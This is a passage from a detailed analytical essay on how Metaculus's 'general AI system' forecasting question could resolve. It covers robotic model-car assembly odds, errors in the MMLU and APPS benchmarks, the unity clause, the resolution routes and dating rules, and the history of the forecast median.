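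| NVIDIA, as HotHardware reports it, real robots | Pins, zip ties, graphics cards | 99% within eight attempts per subtask | Hours of practice on the task, automatic resets |
| Xiaomi, as ITZine reports it, real robot | One nut at a time | 90.2% over three hours | Practice in simulation, nuts from a feeder |
| Galaxea, as Caijing reports it, real robot | Small screws | No figure | Reinforcement learning |

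### Why 99% isn't enough

A robot that rarely fails at a single step can still be very unlikely to finish a whole car. Experiments like those in *BrickCraft* (2026), a paper on robots that build with interlocking bricks, usually measure cumulative success, which the paper defines as the share of trials that complete the first *k* steps without a failure. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a robot has about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps and about a 0.05% chance of completing the 750 steps of the standard Ferrari.

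This assumes that any failure ruins the build. A human builder makes plenty of mistakes, but she notices most of them and puts them right. If the robot repairs a share *r* of its failures, the chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − *r*):

| Share of failures repaired | 300 steps | 750 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.05% |
| Half | 22% | 2% |
| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% |

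Repairing nine out of ten failures helps exactly as much as failing a tenth as often. A robot that fitted parts with 90% reliability per step, about as reliably as Xiaomi's fits nuts, would have to repair nine out of ten failures just to reach the 5% in the first row.

The Gear Bot result gives a rough idea of how far robots are from building the Ferrari. Finishing all ten stages in 2 of 10 trials corresponds to a success rate of about 85% per stage. At that rate, a robot would complete the Ferrari's 112 stages once in about 70 million attempts. Ten trials is a small sample, but even if the true rate of finishing Gear Bot were 5 in 10, the chance of completing the Ferrari would be one in 2,300. An average Ferrari stage also probably takes longer than a Gear Bot stage, which lasts about 30 seconds.

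NVIDIA's 99% success rate doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes retries. A robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% with eight independent attempts. NVIDIA's robots learned from each failure, so their attempts weren't independent. But their system could also reset the scene between trials, and a robot building a model car can't undo a torn decal.

Mistakes that can't be undone limit how much recovery can help. If one failure in ten destroys a part, the robot can repair at most 90% of its failures, and its chance of finishing the standard car is at most 47%, however good it is at noticing them. A spare part would help, but if a person has to realise that the robot needs one and hand it over, the build is no longer autonomous.

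The developer could also keep trying until the robot succeeds, since the condition asks for only one demonstration. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 kits would give about a 64% chance of at least one finished car. That would be an odd way to show "general robotic capabilities", so the administrators should ask how many cars the robot failed to finish, just as they should ask about failed Turing tests.

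### Which obstacles matter most

Recovery from mistakes looks like the biggest obstacle. In *JARVIS*, reflecting on a failed attempt helped the models only inconsistently, and they had difficulty correcting errors once they had made them. Jiang and colleagues had more success by training their robot on its own mistakes and people's corrections. When they disturbed the robot during a task, it still succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 53% for the best model with a short memory. But coping with a disturbance is easier than discovering 200 steps later that a hidden fuel line is loose.

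Flexible parts probably come next, though this judgement is based partly on a lack of evidence. None of the assembly results above involves routing a dozen thin tubes around an engine or sliding a wet decal into place. Robots may be better at these tasks than expected, but there is little reason to assume so until somebody tests them.

Handling small screws seems closer to being solved, because robots already fit fasteners with some success and a developer can add special tools. The remaining difficulties are choosing the right screw from a mixed pile and feeling when it is tight.

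Robots will probably get better at reading the manual without much effort from robotics companies. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that recent robotics gains by its Claude models "have emerged from much more general scaling" and not from a special effort. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the explanation is plausible because following a diagram requires the same abilities as many office tasks.

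The arms are the smallest obstacle. Two-armed robots with cameras, grippers and motorised screwdrivers already exist, and the phrase "appropriate actuators" lets a developer build better ones.

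## Judging the knowledge and programming tests

The last two conditions are exams with published questions and answers. Anyone with access to a system can run them on a computer and compare the score with 90%, without recruiting judges or buying a model car. But the exams contain mistakes. A system that knew everything could still score 90% on the knowledge test, but it would almost certainly have failed an older version of the condition, because so many of the official answers about viruses are wrong. On the programming test, mistakes can raise or lower a score.

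### What MMLU asks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of questions meant to measure how much knowledge language models pick up from their training text. Students collected the 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for American medical licensing exams. About 14,000 of the 15,908 make up the test itself. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and include virology, marketing and prehistory. Every question has four options, so a system that guesses at random gets about 25%.

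One of the mathematics questions uses made-up units. If 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, how many daps are worth 42 baps? The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is 40, since 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps. Other questions need years of study. In one, a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify which damaged blood vessel explains it.

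People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile result on each real exam (around 87% for the medical licensing exams) and guessing where they had no figure. The 90% in the Metaculus condition is therefore roughly the level of a very good candidate in every subject. The criteria describe all the conditions as achievable by at least some humans, but it's doubtful that anyone is that good in all 57 subjects, which include virology, accounting and prehistory.

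In 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, scored 48.9%. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is barely better than guessing.

*Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a survey of AGI forecasts, lists a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, which is 1.3 points short of the required 90%. The survey adds that most of the best models at the time had no score on either MMLU or APPS. Developers have little reason to report a test once the best models all score close to the maximum, because it is no longer useful for comparing them. Leading models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so it would be very surprising if the best models of 2026 couldn't reach 90%. But the administrators would still need an actual score and would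 need to know how the developer got it.

The testing method can change a score by several points. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when each question came after up to five solved examples, but only about 37.7% without them. The criteria don't specify which method to use. It seems fair to let a system reason at length before it answers, since human candidates think too, but not to let it search the web, because the questions and the answer key are both online.

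Metaculus has a separate question about this test, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), and its history suggests that a high score may not resolve a question quickly. The question was still open in November 2025, although its 91 forecasters had by then put a quarter of their probability on dates before the end of 2024. Some of them may have thought that a model had already qualified but that nobody had made the case for it.

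### Two ways to take an average

The condition requires 90% "mean accuracy across all tasks", where the tasks are the 57 subjects. Taken literally, this means the average of the subjects' percentage scores, with each subject counting equally. But the averages in the original paper give more weight to subjects with more questions.

Professional law's share of the test changes the most depending on whether questions or subjects are weighted equally. Law has 1,534 questions, while several subjects have only 100, so it makes up 11% of the test if every question counts equally but less than 2% if every subject does.

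Suppose a system scores 70% in law and 91% in every other subject. It passes if its score is averaged over subjects (90.6%) but fails if it is averaged over questions (88.7%).

The example is realistic because the leading models of 2024 were weak in law, scoring between 64% and 75%. A system may therefore meet the condition even if its developer publishes a single figure just below 90%, or fail it even if the figure is just above. The administrators should ask developers for all 57 scores.

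### The missing 75%

Manifold's older copy of the question includes a minimum of 75% per subject, which was still in the wording that Ånestrand quoted on 4 February 2025. Somebody removed it between then and late February 2026, and the wording on Metaculus in March 2026 requires only the 90% mean.

One possible reason is that the requirement was hard to check, since you can't tell from a single published average whether a system has reached 75% in every subject. Another is that errors in MMLU had made the requirement impossible to meet.

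In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions in each MMLU subject. The experts looked for each question's original source and recorded whether the question and options were clear and whether the official answer was right. From the results, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

Some of the questions are faulty. According to the answer key, the way to prevent outbreaks of Ebola is to send the American army to West Africa. A question on formal logic treats a formula as correct and the same formula without its brackets as incorrect, although the brackets make no difference. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In some college chemistry questions, part of the question appears as option A, and the real option D is missing.

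Virology was by far the worst subject. Of the 100 questions that the experts checked:

- 43 were sound
- 33 had the wrong official answer
- 16 had an unclear question or unclear options
- 4 had no correct option
- 4 had more than one correct option

A system that always gives the right answer is marked wrong on all 33 questions whose official answer is wrong. Even if it happens to match the official answer on every other faulty question, it scores 67%, below the old minimum of 75%.

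The experts didn't check 66 of the 166 questions in the full virology test, so the system could in theory still reach 75%. To do so, it can lose at most 41 questions, and it has already lost 33. No more than 8 of the remaining 66, or about 12%, could have a wrong answer, which is very unlikely given that the rate in the random sample was 33%.

A better objection is that the experts may have made mistakes too. Agreement among the three people who checked virology was good but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If 8 of the 33 verdicts were wrong, the maximum score in the sample would rise to exactly 75%. Even then, a system would need a perfect score on everything else and luck on the unclear questions, so the old requirement would still have been far too strict.

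The scores of real models fit this explanation. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. These scores are only rough, because the same comparison gives GPT-4 91% on all the human sexuality questions and 43% on the sound ones, which is impossible if both figures come from the same set of answers. However, the count of faulty questions doesn't depend on the models' scores.

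College chemistry would have been nearly as bad. It has exactly 100 questions, so the experts checked all of them, and 75 were sound. A system could reach 75% by answering every sound question correctly, but if it missed even one, it would need a lucky guess on a faulty question to get there.

In practice, a system could reach 75% in virology only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key, most likely because it had memorised them. The old requirement would therefore have favoured a system that had memorised the key over one that understood viruses. Such memorisation is plausible, since Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and suggested memorisation as a possible cause.

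The faulty key is therefore a good reason to drop the requirement, but that doesn't prove it was the actual reason. The audit came out in June 2024, eight months before Ånestrand quoted the old wording, so nobody acted on it right away.

But the minimum was meant to ensure that a system had no very weak subjects, and a mean can't do that. A system that averages 92% in 56 subjects now passes even if it gets every question in the 57th wrong. Metaculus could have kept most of the benefit by exempting only virology from the minimum.

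### How much the mistakes matter for the 90%

Faulty questions are much less of an obstacle to the 90% mean, because most subjects have few of them. The table shows the lowest and highest scores that a system with perfect knowledge could get. It would get the lowest if it were marked wrong on every faulty question, and the highest if it were marked wrong only on those with a wrong official answer.

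| Part of MMLU | Loses every faulty question | Loses only wrong official answers |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43% | 67% |
| Logical fallacies | 74% | 97% |
| College chemistry | 75% | 79% |
| Professional law | 82% | 98% |
| Mean over all questions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mean over all subjects | 94.1% | 98.1% |

A perfect system would probably score about 95% across all questions. When a question had two right options, it would pick the one marked correct about half the time, and when a question made no sense, it would gain some marks by guessing. It would therefore pass comfortably.

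Faulty questions leave an imperfect system less room for error than the 90% threshold suggests. If it were marked wrong on every faulty question, it would need to answer 96% of the sound ones correctly to reach 90% overall. If it were marked wrong only on the questions with wrong official answers, it would need 91% of the rest. Both figures are higher than the 89.8% estimated for experts.

The audited questions are available separately as MMLU-Redux, so a developer could report a score on the sound questions alone. That score would measure knowledge better, but the condition names the original dataset. A system that scored 89% on the original and 95% on the sound questions would fail if the administrators applied the wording strictly.

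### How APPS marks a program

For the programming test, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. They sorted them into three levels:

- Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text, are within reach of most people with a year or two of experience.
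- Interview problems need a less obvious method, and resemble the questions that companies ask programmers at job interviews.
- Competition problems are as hard as those in the most advanced school and university contests.

Half of the APPS problems are for training models and half are for testing them. The condition's wording, "interview-level problems found in the APPS benchmark", could cover both halves. The sensible choice is the 3,000 interview problems in the test half, since developers are free to train on the others.

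The system reads a description of the problem, about 290 words long on average, and writes a program in Python. Testing software runs the program on a series of inputs and checks each output. Each input with its correct output is a test case. A problem in the test half has about 21 test cases on average, and the system doesn't see them while it works.

In one problem, a program must count the even numbers inside a string of digits. For 1234 the answer is six (2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234). Suppose this problem had 20 test cases, and a program passed 19 but crashed when the string was a single digit. The program would score 95% on the average share of test cases passed, a more lenient measure that APPS also reports. Under strict accuracy it would score zero, the same as a program that doesn't run at all.

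To meet the condition, a system has to pass every test case on at least 2,700 of the 3,000 problems.

The system also gets only one attempt per problem, and extra attempts can raise the score a lot. OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, solved about 4% of the introductory problems when it wrote one program for each, but 25% when it could write 1,000 for each and the testers counted the best one.

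The wording leaves unclear whether a system may write several drafts in private. Many problem descriptions include a few example inputs with their outputs, and a system can use these to test its drafts before submitting one. *AlphaCode*, the programming system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), filtered its programs this way. Allowing this seems reasonable, because a human programmer would do the same. The condition does rule out using the hidden test cases to choose the best draft.

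### The scores so far

The first models solved almost none of the interview problems. The best, a version of GPT-2 further trained on code, solved 0.70%. GPT-3 solved one problem out of 3,000, and the researchers thought it might have memorised the solution or got lucky.

Ånestrand gave GPT-4's score on APPS as 22%, though he didn't specify the level of the problems. He had no APPS score for OpenAI's o3, so he estimated one from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported issues in real software projects. GPT-4 had also scored about 22% on that test, and o3 reportedly 71.7%, so he guessed that o3 would get more than 50% on APPS.

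The guess is reasonable, but it can't show whether a system would reach 90%. It relies on one model scoring similarly on two quite different tests, and nothing suggests that the scores would stay similar as models improved. It is also out of date, since o3 is far behind the best models of 2026. Those models may well solve nine out of ten interview problems, but that is a judgement about their general programming ability rather than a result on APPS.

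Researchers still use the benchmark. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, uses it as one of four sets of test problems. However, a paper's result may cover only part of the test. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) used a random sample of 300 problems, 180 of them interview-level, because running all 5,000 was expensive. Several earlier papers had done the same.

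A sample of 180 problems is large enough to compare two methods with very different scores, but too small to show reliably whether a system can solve 90% of the interview problems. A system that could solve 88% of them would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 90% on a sample of that size. On the full set of 3,000, its chance would be well below 1%, so the administrators should insist on the full set.

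### When the test cases are wrong

A test case can mislead in two ways. It can let a wrong program pass, or it can make a correct program fail.

Wrong programs pass when there are too few test cases to catch the error, as Hendrycks and colleagues were aware. Some of their problems have only two test cases, and some have only two possible outputs, such as YES and NO. If a problem had both, a program that picked an output at random would pass both test cases a quarter of the time.

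The researchers checked by hand the programs by GPT-Neo, an early model, that had passed the tests on problems with two or three test cases. On problems with two test cases, 8 of the 12 passing programs were wrong, compared with only 1 of 6 on problems with three.

"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" concluded that false passes, meaning wrong programs that passed the tests, were a small problem. It divided their number by the hundreds of wrong programs that could have passed, which gave a rate below 1%. But GPT-Neo's wrong programs were mostly nowhere near right. A stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to be almost right, with an error that shows up only on unusual inputs, and two test cases will often miss that kind of error. The rate for a current model could therefore be much higher.

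The researchers' calculation implies that 890 problems have two test cases and 765 have three. Together these make up about a third of the test half across all levels, which is more than "some" suggests. They say the problems with two test cases come mainly from Kattis.

Mistakes in the other direction matter more for the condition, because they limit how high even a perfect programmer can score. The researchers assumed that no correct program would fail, since the test cases came from websites with many users, who would probably have noticed a wrong one. But copying a problem into a dataset can introduce new mistakes. The *AlphaCode* paper mentions some APPS problems in Russian, which a capable system can read, and one with no description, which even a capable system can't solve.

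Grading may also go wrong on problems with several correct answers. If a problem asks for any shortest route through a maze, dozens of routes may be correct. The original website can check whether a route is valid, but software that compares the output with one stored route would fail a correct program that found a different one.

Unlike on MMLU, a system can't recover many of these marks by guessing. A faulty multiple-choice question still offers a one-in-four chance, but a program that has to match a strange output on every test case has almost none. The table shows how many of the sound problems a system would have to solve if a given share of the 3,000 rejected every correct program:

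| Share of problems that reject correct programs | Share of the others needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 2% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 94.7% |
| 8% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 100% |
| More than 10% | Impossible without false passes |

The known examples are far too few to show that the share is anywhere near 10%, and they may not be interview problems. Ånestrand also raised the possibility that APPS contains too many errors. I can't estimate this well, but it is fairly easy to check. APPS comes with 232,421 programs written by people, an average of about 23 per problem, and anyone can run them on the test cases. If nearly all the human solutions to a problem fail, its test cases are probably wrong.

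The administrators could do the same with the problems a system failed. Suppose it scored 87%, and human solutions also failed on half of the problems it got wrong. It would have solved about 93% of the sound problems, which is surely what the condition was meant to measure, but its official score would still be too low.

### Problems that the models have seen

A model can also score well on APPS by recalling memorized solutions. The problems were already public when the researchers collected them, and so were many solutions. Since 2021, anyone has been able to download the whole dataset, including the test cases.

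Before training GPT-2 on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, the researchers removed projects whose keywords suggested common programming exercises. GPT-Neo's training data had no such filter. They argued that memorisation couldn't explain all of the results, because the models did worse on harder problems, while pure memorisation should have worked equally well at every level of difficulty.

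That argument is weaker for later models. People may have posted more solutions to the easier problems, in which case a model that relied partly on memory would also do better on those.

Developers can also train on the test problems by accident. The training set of CodeContests, a large collection of competition problems, overlaps with the test half of APPS. The *AlphaCode* paper warns against training on it before reporting an APPS score. A company that trains on a large part of the public internet would find such overlap much harder to avoid.

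The condition doesn't require the problems to be new to the system, so a memorised solution counts as much as an original one. Memorising the expected outputs of the test cases may help a system reach 90%, even if some problems are faulty. The administrators can check for memorisation by comparing the system's score with its results on recent problems of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the test problems would suggest that the system had memorised solutions.

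### Can a newer test replace APPS?

Newer tests fix some of these faults. CodeContests+ replaces the test cases in CodeContests with better ones, so that fewer wrong programs pass. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from recent contests, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

A strong result on either would be good evidence that a system can program at interview level, especially if it could also solve harder problems. But it wouldn't strictly meet the condition, because the criteria explicitly name MMLU and APPS. They allow a "sufficiently similar" demonstration only for the Turing test and the model car.

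A LiveCodeBench score can't substitute for an APPS score because it doesn't measure how many APPS problems have broken test cases. A system could solve every new problem it was given and still score 89% on APPS because of those test cases.

SWE-bench Verified would be an even worse replacement, because it tests fixing bugs in large software projects rather than writing short programs, and it has serious flaws. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

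Developers don't need a replacement anyway. Running APPS takes 3,000 short programs and some computer time, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a leading model. It is far easier than arranging two hours with a panel of expert judges or providing a robot that can fit spark plug leads.

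## Deciding that one system has met every condition

A single system must pass all four tests to settle the question. A company with one chatbot that seems human for two hours and a separate robot that builds the model Ferrari would not necessarily have a general AI system in Metaculus's sense. The administrators also need a valid way to resolve the question and a date to enter as the answer. The criteria cover each of these points in only a sentence or two and leave much open to dispute.

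### What makes a system unified

The criteria require "a single unified software system" that can, for example, explain an exam answer or report its progress as it builds the car. According to a note in the wording on Manifold, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks, and isn't really a test of introspection.

A system can match the examples and still be the kind of system the clause is meant to exclude. Suppose a robot program can only build the Ferrari and log each step. A separate chatbot reads the log and announces, "I have just fitted the left mirror." The chatbot is reporting progress and naming parts, but it did none of the work. The administrators should therefore treat the examples as evidence of integration and base their decision on the purpose of the clause.

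A better check is to ask about something that isn't in the log, such as why the arm has stopped. An integrated system could reply that it has picked up a screw meant for metal and the hole is in plastic, then go and find the right one. The chatbot with the log could only repeat that stage 60 is in progress.

The explanations don't have to be faithful. A language model may give a neat reason for an exam answer that has little to do with how it arrived at the answer, and the remark about introspection seems to allow this. A false report about the car is more worrying, because if the system says it has fitted a part that is lying on the floor, its language software probably isn't properly connected to the software that controls the assembly.

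A "software system" doesn't include the robot's arms, so a developer can use different hardware without creating a new system. It also doesn't have to be a single neural network. Many chatbots already combine a language model with a search tool and a program for running code, and most people would still call the result one system.

### Applying the clause to different designs

The easiest design to accept is a single model that does every task. It takes in text, sound and camera images, and produces either words or robot arm movements. If it can talk about the car while building it, it is unified on any reasonable reading.

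The wording allows a developer to train such a model on exactly these four tasks. The model wouldn't be cobbled together from separate parts, but the clause also requires it to be "applicable to many problems", and it might not be. This is a fairly small worry here, because expert judges can test so many things in two hours that a narrow system would probably fail the Turing test. It is more serious for the weak AI question, which has an easier Turing test.

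A language model that calls a separate robot model is harder to judge. The language model uses the booklet and camera images to choose each step. It sends an instruction, such as "push the tyre onto the left rear wheel", to the robot model, which turns it into arm movements. The language model then checks the result and sends the next instruction.

The argument for accepting this design is that the same language model takes the other three tests and also does the reading, planning and checking for the car, but the robot model looks a lot like a specialised part, which counts against it.

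I think the answer should depend on what else the robot model can do. If it can also pack a suitcase and clear a table, it is a general tool, and the whole system applies to many problems. If it can only handle the parts of this Ferrari, the clause should exclude it. The administrators could ask the developer to have the same combination assemble a flat-pack stool without any retraining. It would also help if the developer had been using the combination for other work before the test.

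Some language models, such as the coding agents in NVIDIA's experiments, write the robot's control programs themselves. That design should normally pass, because writing a program to move an arm is the system's own work, just as writing a program for an APPS problem is. The case for passing it is weaker if engineers have supplied a library of ready-made movements for this kit.

In the weakest design, the developer fine-tunes two copies of one base model, giving one further training to hold a conversation and the other further training to control the robot. The conversational version can't build the car, and the robot version may have become worse at conversation, since training on one task can weaken a model's performance on others. If neither version can meet all four conditions, sharing a base model shouldn't be enough for them to count as one system.

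Product names could hide this problem. A company might report conversation and exam results for "Model 9" and a finished car for "Model 9 Robotics", and many journalists would credit Model 9 with everything. The administrators should ask which version took each test.

But not every difference between tests creates a new system. Jones and Bergen's persona was only a prompt, and a model with a different prompt is still the same model. A small add-on also seems acceptable if it leaves the base model unchanged and the system switches it on by itself when it needs the robot. It is more doubtful whether two full copies count as one system when software sends each request to the right copy. The case for counting them as one would be stronger if each copy could see and explain what the other had done.

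| Design | Judgement | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| One model that talks and drives the robot | Clear pass | It can't talk about the car while building it |
| Language model that writes its own robot programs | Probably a pass | Engineers wrote the movements for this kit |
| Language model that calls a general robot model | Disputable, but probably a pass | The combination fails at unrelated jobs |
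| Language model that calls a Ferrari-only robot model | Disputable, but probably a fail | The robot model turns out to handle other objects |
| Two fine-tuned versions that share information | Disputable | Neither can explain the other's work |
| Two fine-tuned versions with no connection | Probably a fail | One of them can meet all four conditions alone |

If a developer trains a special version for the Turing test, for instance one that no longer admits to being an AI, that version also has to sit the exams and build the car. Rebuilding the car takes much more work than repeating the exams, so the developer should settle on a version before the robot starts building.

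### Three routes to resolution

The question resolves by whichever of these comes first:

- a direct demonstration of one system meeting all four conditions
- a confident, credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet them
- a majority vote of a committee consisting of Barnett and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith

The demonstration can be spread over several events, as long as they all test the same system. For example, the company could run the exams in spring and an outside laboratory could test the robot in autumn. A system that passed three tests but only made a promising attempt at the car wouldn't qualify, because the criteria require it to meet "ALL" of the conditions, with the word in capitals.

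The developers only have to state that the system *is able* to meet the conditions, which requires no test. A single demonstration is sufficient for the Turing test and robot conditions, but the wording leaves room for other evidence. A company could therefore settle the question without holding a Turing test or a robot demonstration, provided people had good reason to believe its statement.

The wording requires a confident statement by the developer about an existing system. "We expect our system could probably do this" isn't confident, and a plan for next year's model isn't about an existing system. A customer's claim doesn't count because the customer isn't the developer, and a junior employee's post on social media is at best a doubtful case. The statement also has to cover "these criteria", meaning all four conditions and presumably the unity clause.

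The criteria don't specify who decides whether a statement is credible, but in practice the administrators would have to. They should be strict about the Turing test. A company that has published high exam scores and a video of the finished car has good evidence for three of the conditions. If it then adds that the system would surely fool expert judges for two hours, it is predicting something that is hard to know without trying. The administrators would also have no test design to approve.

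The most realistic way for the question to resolve may be through a mixture of demonstrations and statements by the company. The company would demonstrate the abilities it had its own reasons to test, and somebody would ask about the remaining conditions. For example, a journalist might read out all four conditions, and the head of research might reply, "Yes, our current system can do all of that." That answer could count, as long as the company stood by it and had results to support it.

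A general claim to have built AGI wouldn't count, because companies use other definitions. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." That definition doesn't include a Turing test, model car or exam. A system could do most office jobs better than people but be unable to assemble the model car, or it could meet all four Metaculus conditions but be too unreliable for most paid work.

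The newsletter discusses a claim by AI policy writer Dean Ball that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others concerned about the risks of AI disagreed. The general AI question wouldn't have resolved even if everyone had agreed with Ball, because he wasn't one of the model's developers and his claim wasn't about the four conditions.

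Barnett has a lot of influence over the committee, since he has one of the three votes and chooses the people who cast the other two. The criteria don't require a demonstration or a company statement, so the committee could decide that a system qualifies based on strong results on other tests, even if the developer didn't know about the question. That would help because many companies no longer report MMLU and APPS scores.

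The wording is less helpful if the committee votes no. The criteria list three ways to reach a yes, and "whichever comes first" suggests that a valid demonstration would still count after a negative vote. But people would be most likely to call for a vote because they disagreed about whether a demonstration was valid. It would be sensible to treat the committee's decision as final unless new evidence emerges. The criteria also don't cover what happens if Barnett is unavailable or works for the company that built the system.

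### Which date becomes the answer

The answer is the date of the first public report that describes the system "and its capabilities", even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later.

Suppose that on 6 March 2028 a company announces a new system. In its report, the company says that the system passed a two-hour Turing test and scored 93% on MMLU and 91% on APPS, but does not mention robots. On 14 September, a university group publishes a paper and a video in which the same version of the system builds the Ferrari. Sceptics object that an assistant moved a lamp during the build, and a long argument follows. On 10 May 2029, the committee votes two to one that the system qualifies.

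The wording clearly rules out 10 May 2029, because that is the date of the judgement. The best answer is 14 September 2028, because one capability the system needed to qualify had not been publicly reported before then.

The case for March isn't silly, however. The company did describe the system and some of its capabilities in March, and the rule on dates doesn't include the word "all". It also doesn't require anyone to have demonstrated the capabilities by the date of the report. The strength of this argument depends on what exactly the company wrote, and small changes to the example can move the answer by months:

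| Change to the example | Best-supported date |
|---|---|
| In March, the company also says the system can build such a model from printed instructions | 6 March 2028 |
| In March, the company only calls robotics "a promising direction" | 14 September 2028 |
| The university uses a newer version, whose other results appear on 2 November | 2 November 2028 |
| The robot builds the car in private in June, and a newspaper reveals the details on 20 July | 20 July 2028 |
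| The committee rejects the build because of the lamp, and a clean one follows on 1 February 2029 | 1 February 2029 |

Under the first row, if nobody believes the company in March, its statement isn't credible and the question stays open. But if the committee later decides that the system qualifies, the date could still be March, because that was when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities.

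The newspaper case is also open to dispute. The question's title says "publicly announced", which suggests an official announcement. However, any report available to the general public counts under the rule on dates, and Metaculus gives the criteria priority over other text on the page.

The date may also affect who gets points. An old Metaculus page for the weak AI question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has a notice saying that users who forecast only after a question has resolved neither gained nor lost points. If the site applied that rule from 14 September, anyone who first forecast during the eight months of argument would get no points.

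### How the text has changed

The criteria must have changed since the question opened, which Metaculus says was on 23 August 2020. The MMLU paper came out in September 2020 and the APPS paper in May 2021, so the two exam conditions must have been added later. A reference to a "circa-2021" model car would also have been strange in the summer of 2020. People were quoting all four conditions by 2022, so the main rewrite probably happened between May 2021 and some time in 2022.

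The original wording and the exact dates of the edits haven't been found. They may be in the discussion under the question, which had 650 comments by March 2026.

Barnett presumably adapted the unity clause from the weak AI question, which opened seven months earlier. The old page for that question has the same rule on dates and almost the same clause, but with different examples. The system has to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a pronoun puzzle, or identify objects while playing a video game. Borrowing the clause would explain why a robot has to identify objects while it builds a car, a slightly odd requirement because it couldn't build the car without recognising the parts.

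He also seems to have changed the committee's role. On the old page, the committee rules only when people dispute whether a system qualifies, while in the general AI question it is a separate way to resolve the question. The old page describes its tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but the general AI question only requires that at least some humans can do the tasks.

The title has probably changed as well. The web address of the general AI question still contains the words "date of artificial general intelligence", although the title now refers to a "general AI system".

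In the March 2026 wording, Metaculus links the model car to an archived copy of De Agostini's assembly guides, which confirms that the condition refers to De Agostini's kit. The archived copy is dated 9 January 2025, so the link must have been added on or after that day. The 75% minimum for each MMLU subject was removed after early February 2025, possibly in the same round of edits.

These changes cause trouble for anyone who relies on a copy of the criteria. Manifold promises to resolve its market by the same criteria as Metaculus but still displays the older wording. If a system met the new criteria and failed the old ones, traders could reasonably disagree about what they had bet on. Anyone judging a system should first save a dated copy of the Metaculus text, because the criteria don't specify which version applies if somebody edits them during a dispute.

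The closing date also changed, from 24 December 2199 (as of August 2025) to January 2080, sometime between October 2025 and February 2026. The scale on the page in March 2026 ended in 2079. If nobody has announced a qualifying system by the new deadline, the question will presumably resolve as later than the end of the scale. The earlier deadline gives a forecaster who was 25 in 2026 a fair chance of living to see her score, since she would be about 79.

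## How the median moved from August 2020 to late 2026

The median for the general AI question has changed direction three times. It moved later during 2021, earlier by about 25 years between spring 2022 and mid-2023, later by three years in 2025, and earlier again in the second half of 2026. In October 2026 the median was November 2030, seven months later than in February 2025.

The 2025 and 2026 readings below come from Metaculus pages or saved copies of them. Earlier readings come from people who wrote the figure down at the time.

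| Date of reading | Median | Years away | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 23 | 2032 to 2067 | Unknown |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | October 2031 | 8 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | 10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038 | 1,499 |
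| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | 28 November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 13 October 2028 to June 2045 | 1.8k |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | Unknown | 1.8k |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Unknown | 1.8k |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | Unknown | 1.9k |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 | Unknown | 1.9k |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | 1.9k |

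### Where it started

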